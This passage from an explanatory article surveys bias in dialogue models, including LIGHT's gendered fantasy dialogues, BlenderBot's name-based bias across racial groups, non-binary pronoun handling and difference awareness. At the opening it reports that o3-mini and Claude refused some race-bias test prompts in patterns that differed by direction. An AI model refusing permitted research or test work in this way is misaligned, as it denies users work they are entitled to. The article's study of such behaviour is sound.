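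The refusals are more worrying, because users would notice them. Nearly all were in the tests about race. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the usual association, for example by pairing Black Americans' names with pleasant words, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule followed the usual association. A developer who counted only offensive answers would miss this difference.

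### What the characters do

"She draws her sword" and "she fetches her broom" each contain two female words, so counting gendered words gives the same result for both. McGuire and Tomuro (2023), in *What Can You Do with a Sword?*, compared the actions themselves in quests from LIGHT and in new quests generated by models trained on it. They studied affordances, the actions a setting makes possible for a particular character. For example, a knight can wield a sword, but a dragon probably can't.

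Male characters had a wider range of possible actions than female characters, but the actions they took were less varied and mostly involved a sword. McGuire and Tomuro turned the quests into playable games and trained artificial players on them. Players trained only on games with male characters did significantly better than those trained only on games with female characters. The researchers take this as a sign that the difference in actions affects play, although games that repeatedly require a sword may be easier to learn.

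Counterfactual data augmentation could close part of this gap if a developer applied it to the quests as well as the dialogues. A queen would then be able to do everything a king can, and would use a sword as readily as he does. An audit should compare equal numbers of male and female characters, because LIGHT has more male characters, and a larger group will usually show a wider range of actions even if every character has the same choices.

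Roles can follow a gendered pattern even when the women are heroic. In *Archetypes and gender in fiction*, Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) analysed 72 million ratings of 2,000 characters, mostly from film and television. The ratings came from visitors to a quiz website, who scored characters on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as emotional and logical. The researchers reduced the trait pairs to six scales, including one from Fool to Hero, where heroes are powerful, capable and purposeful.

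The median female character scored 2.09 toward Hero, compared with 1.41 for the median male character. Women also scored higher as Adventurers, at 0.64 compared with 0.25. But raters tended to see more heroic characters as more masculine, whether the characters were men or women. Hermione Granger from *Harry Potter* is one example. Women's ratings also varied less than men's, which suggests that writers give them a narrower range of personalities.

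Beauregard and colleagues conclude that putting more women on screen has not changed how women are expected to behave in stories. Their data cannot establish this, because they did not compare older stories with newer ones. The ratings reflect the audience as well as the writing. If viewers think of competence as masculine, they will rate a capable woman as masculine however she is written.

Female characters on screen already tend to be Heroes and Adventurers. Another ambitious adventurer, like the one in the instructions for LIGHT's new characters, would therefore add less variety than a woman who is lazy, pompous or bad at her job.

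### Training before and after the fix

None of the remedies for LIGHT changed the 2.2 billion Reddit examples on which the models were pretrained. The new dialogues that Dinan and colleagues collected contain about one utterance for every 330,000 of those examples.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the last stage of training has far more influence than the amount of data in it suggests. Fine-tuning on LIGHT alone raised the male share of gendered words well above the Reddit model's share, and adding gender-swapped copies of the data brought it slightly below the Reddit model's.

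It is less clear that a small dataset can change what the model has learned from Reddit about women's roles. LIGHT contains no dentists or football coaches, so swapping its kings and queens may have little effect on how a model portrays either. A developer could test this by giving the model modern scenes before and after fine-tuning. Developers could also change the earlier training text, but when Qian and colleagues did so for RoBERTa, gender bias fell modestly on the full dataset.

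A model can also form a bias after training. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes a hiring game in which candidates belong to four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. All candidates are equally likely to succeed in every job. When people played the game, those who got bad feedback after hiring a Tufa doctor were unlikely to hire another. Language models were even more likely than people to develop such biases.

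Nobody could have removed this bias from the training data, because the groups did not exist in it. A game merchant that remembers its customers could similarly become biased against elves after two bad sales to them. Some designers might want a biased merchant, but they would want to choose which one.

### Gender and race together

Smith and Williams measured BlenderBot's gender bias separately for names common among four racial or ethnic groups, before and after name scrambling. The table's first two columns show the gender classifier's accuracy in percentage points above 50%.

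The other columns cover word choice. The researchers sorted BlenderBot's vocabulary into eight groups by the combination of gender and race each word most often went with. Each figure is the percentage by which BlenderBot overused a group's words after names associated with that gender and race.

| Names common among | Gender score, before | After | Overuse, women's names, before | After | Overuse, men's names, before | After |
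|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 1.64 | 0.22 | 10.60 | 0.90 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Black Americans | 1.02 | −0.03 | 2.44 | 2.35 | 4.61 | 1.59 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.81 | 0.10 | 4.11 | 1.85 | 5.53 | 0.88 |
| Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders | 0.37 | 0.06 | 2.14 | 1.11 | 2.82 | 1.17 |

For Black Americans' names, the gender score fell almost to zero. That score compares Black women's names only with Black men's, so it does not measure whether BlenderBot still treats Black people differently from other people.

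A low gender bias score is also weak evidence of fairness, because it can hide a different bias. Names common among Asian Americans had the lowest score before any bias reduction, perhaps because BlenderBot often could not classify them as male or female. BlenderBot also called these names "interesting" more often than other names. A chatbot that treats a name as foreign may score low simply because it applies no gender stereotypes to the person.

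Word overuse fell by more than 90% for white women's names but hardly changed for Black women's names, which had the highest figure of the eight groups after treatment. An average over all women would have hidden this difference. Compared with the control model, where the figure for Black women's names was 4.83, name scrambling roughly halved it. The remaining differences between groups are small enough that some may be due to chance.

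A more basic problem is that swapping gendered words can balance the genders within each race while leaving the gap between races unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 100 people in each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Sixty of the Black women are servants, compared with ten people in each of the other groups. After a developer adds gender-swapped copies, 35% of both Black women and Black men are servants, compared with 10% of white women and white men.

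The gender swap removes the gender gap, but Black characters are still 3.5 times as likely as white ones to be servants. The swap also gives Black men a stereotype that the original data attached only to Black women. Swapping race as well would remove the racial gap, but English has few word pairs for this, so the developer would need people or a language model to rewrite the text.

### People outside the two categories

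LIGHT's neutral characters include guards, animals and trees, and the label doesn't show whether any of them is non-binary. Bias control has the same gap because none of its four tags specifies a non-binary character.

Dinan and colleagues suggest that future work should represent gender more continuously. A continuous scale would allow for words that are only slightly male or female, but it would still run from male to female. On a scale from *she* to *he*, *table* and a word for a non-binary person could both score zero. Calado's *Some Myths About Bias* (2025) draws on queer studies to argue that this kind of binary thinking extends beyond gender and limits how well such methods work.

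Swaps can also introduce non-binary pronouns. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) took 462,345 Wikipedia biographies and replaced between 10% and 50% of the binary pronouns with neopronouns, such as *xe*. Singular *they* is more difficult because, as *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* points out, it looks the same as the plural, while neopronouns do not. In "They are at the gate", for example, a model cannot tell whether "they" refers to one person or several.

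Models have handled gender-neutral pronouns poorly. *MISGENDERED* (2023) stated a person's pronouns and had language models fill in a missing one in the next sentence. The models were right 34.2% of the time for pronouns such as singular *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to at most 64.7%. In Dutch, *Transforming Dutch* (2024) found that a program for linking pronouns to people did 12.5 percentage points worse with the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* and 30.9 points worse with *die*, which is also an ordinary Dutch word for *that*.

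These results are old by the standards of language models. ChatGPT used the right pronoun in the stories that Gaba and colleagues collected, but many of the stories still dwelt on the character's identity.

A pronoun swap avoids that fault because it leaves the rest of the text alone. If a program rewrote LIGHT's wife as a non-binary spouse, the spouse would still spend the day cooking and cleaning, and nobody would mention gender. But the swap can only give non-binary characters lives written for men or women, with nothing specific to being non-binary. A developer who wants characters whose lives reflect being non-binary would have to hire non-binary writers.

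### Should a medieval world be unequal?

Better methods cannot settle what a fair game should contain. Dinan and colleagues say that there is "no obligation to recreate historical biases" and that writers can invent a world where men and women are equal. This is a strong argument for a fantasy game, because players come to enjoy themselves, and a woman who faces condescension at work may not want more of it from the game's characters.

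Historical accuracy is a weak defence of the bias in LIGHT. Its "shady lady" character says she has the "king's evil", which she describes as syphilis, but the name historically referred to scrofula, a form of tuberculosis. Its queen says she spends her days embroidering and talking with the ladies, but some medieval queens ruled countries, so a more accurate game would give her more power.

The best argument for keeping some inequality in the dialogues is that stories about injustice have to depict it. The wife in LIGHT can tell the merchant not to take that tone with her only because he has been rude. The shady lady has no other way to support herself, and her persona describes a bleak future. Dinan and colleagues list her among their examples of gender bias, but a reader could also take her story as a protest against how such women had to live. A developer who removed every character like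 her would lose some of the game's best material.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different decisions. A writer may choose to make one world unequal, though even there wives can talk about more than housework. A model that learned inequality from its data will reproduce it in games where nobody asked for it. Equality is therefore the better default, as long as designers can change it.

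### Should a chatbot ignore who the user is?

Smith and Williams aim for a chatbot that assumes nothing about a person from their name. A name is only a hint about someone's gender or race, and most requests, such as one for a broccoli recipe, do not depend on either.

The argument against ignoring identity is strongest when people state their own identity and the correct answer depends on it. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the military draft in the United States, which applies to men but not women, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would misinform some of them. Their benchmark has about 16,000 questions on when to treat groups differently. Across ten models, the ability to distinguish these cases was separate from other kinds of fairness, and existing methods of reducing bias sometimes made it worse.

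*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers the more hopeful explanation that models may detect relevant differences but default to the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. Prompting them to identify the differences before deciding improved their answers on four benchmarks.

In most cases, a sensible rule is to use a person's identity only when they have stated it and it changes the right answer. If a player says that her character is a queen, a servant who replies "Yes, sire" has ignored her stated gender, and one who asks about her embroidery has stereotyped her. The rule does not settle questions of value. Wang, Phan and colleagues suggest that calling a girl a terrorist may do less harm than calling a Muslim person one, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about that.

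Training a model to be more inclusive can also create new imbalances. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT models rated violence against women as far less acceptable than comparable violence against men. Some people would call this difference bias, and others would call it a reasonable response to who usually gets hurt.

### Is neutral text fair?

Neutral wording avoids guessing a person's gender and can include everyone. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) describes a program that changes "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" to "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". The new sentence fits a girl, a boy or a non-binary child. In a game, neutral wording would let players imagine a guard however they like.

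The objection to leaving a character's identity blank is that many readers will imagine a man. Bailey and colleagues found that English writers use *person* more like a word for men than like a word for women. Something similar may happen with race. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes studies in the United States, Japan and India in which people tended to think of AI systems as white, even when the systems had no face, voice or name. Those studies were not about fictional characters, but they are a reason to suspect that readers also fill in an identity the text leaves out.

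Making dialogue gender-neutral can remove women along with the stereotypes. The combined LIGHT model would hardly ever produce a reply that mentions a queen, a sister or a female blacksmith if every reply had the neutral tag.

Whether neutral or gendered wording is better depends on whom the text is about. Neutral wording is better when a chatbot does not know a real person's gender, because a wrong guess could offend. A fictional blacksmith has no gender until somebody writes one, so making her a woman cannot misgender anyone. If a game's developers leave every blacksmith's gender open, some players will imagine women, but the game will never show a female blacksmith.
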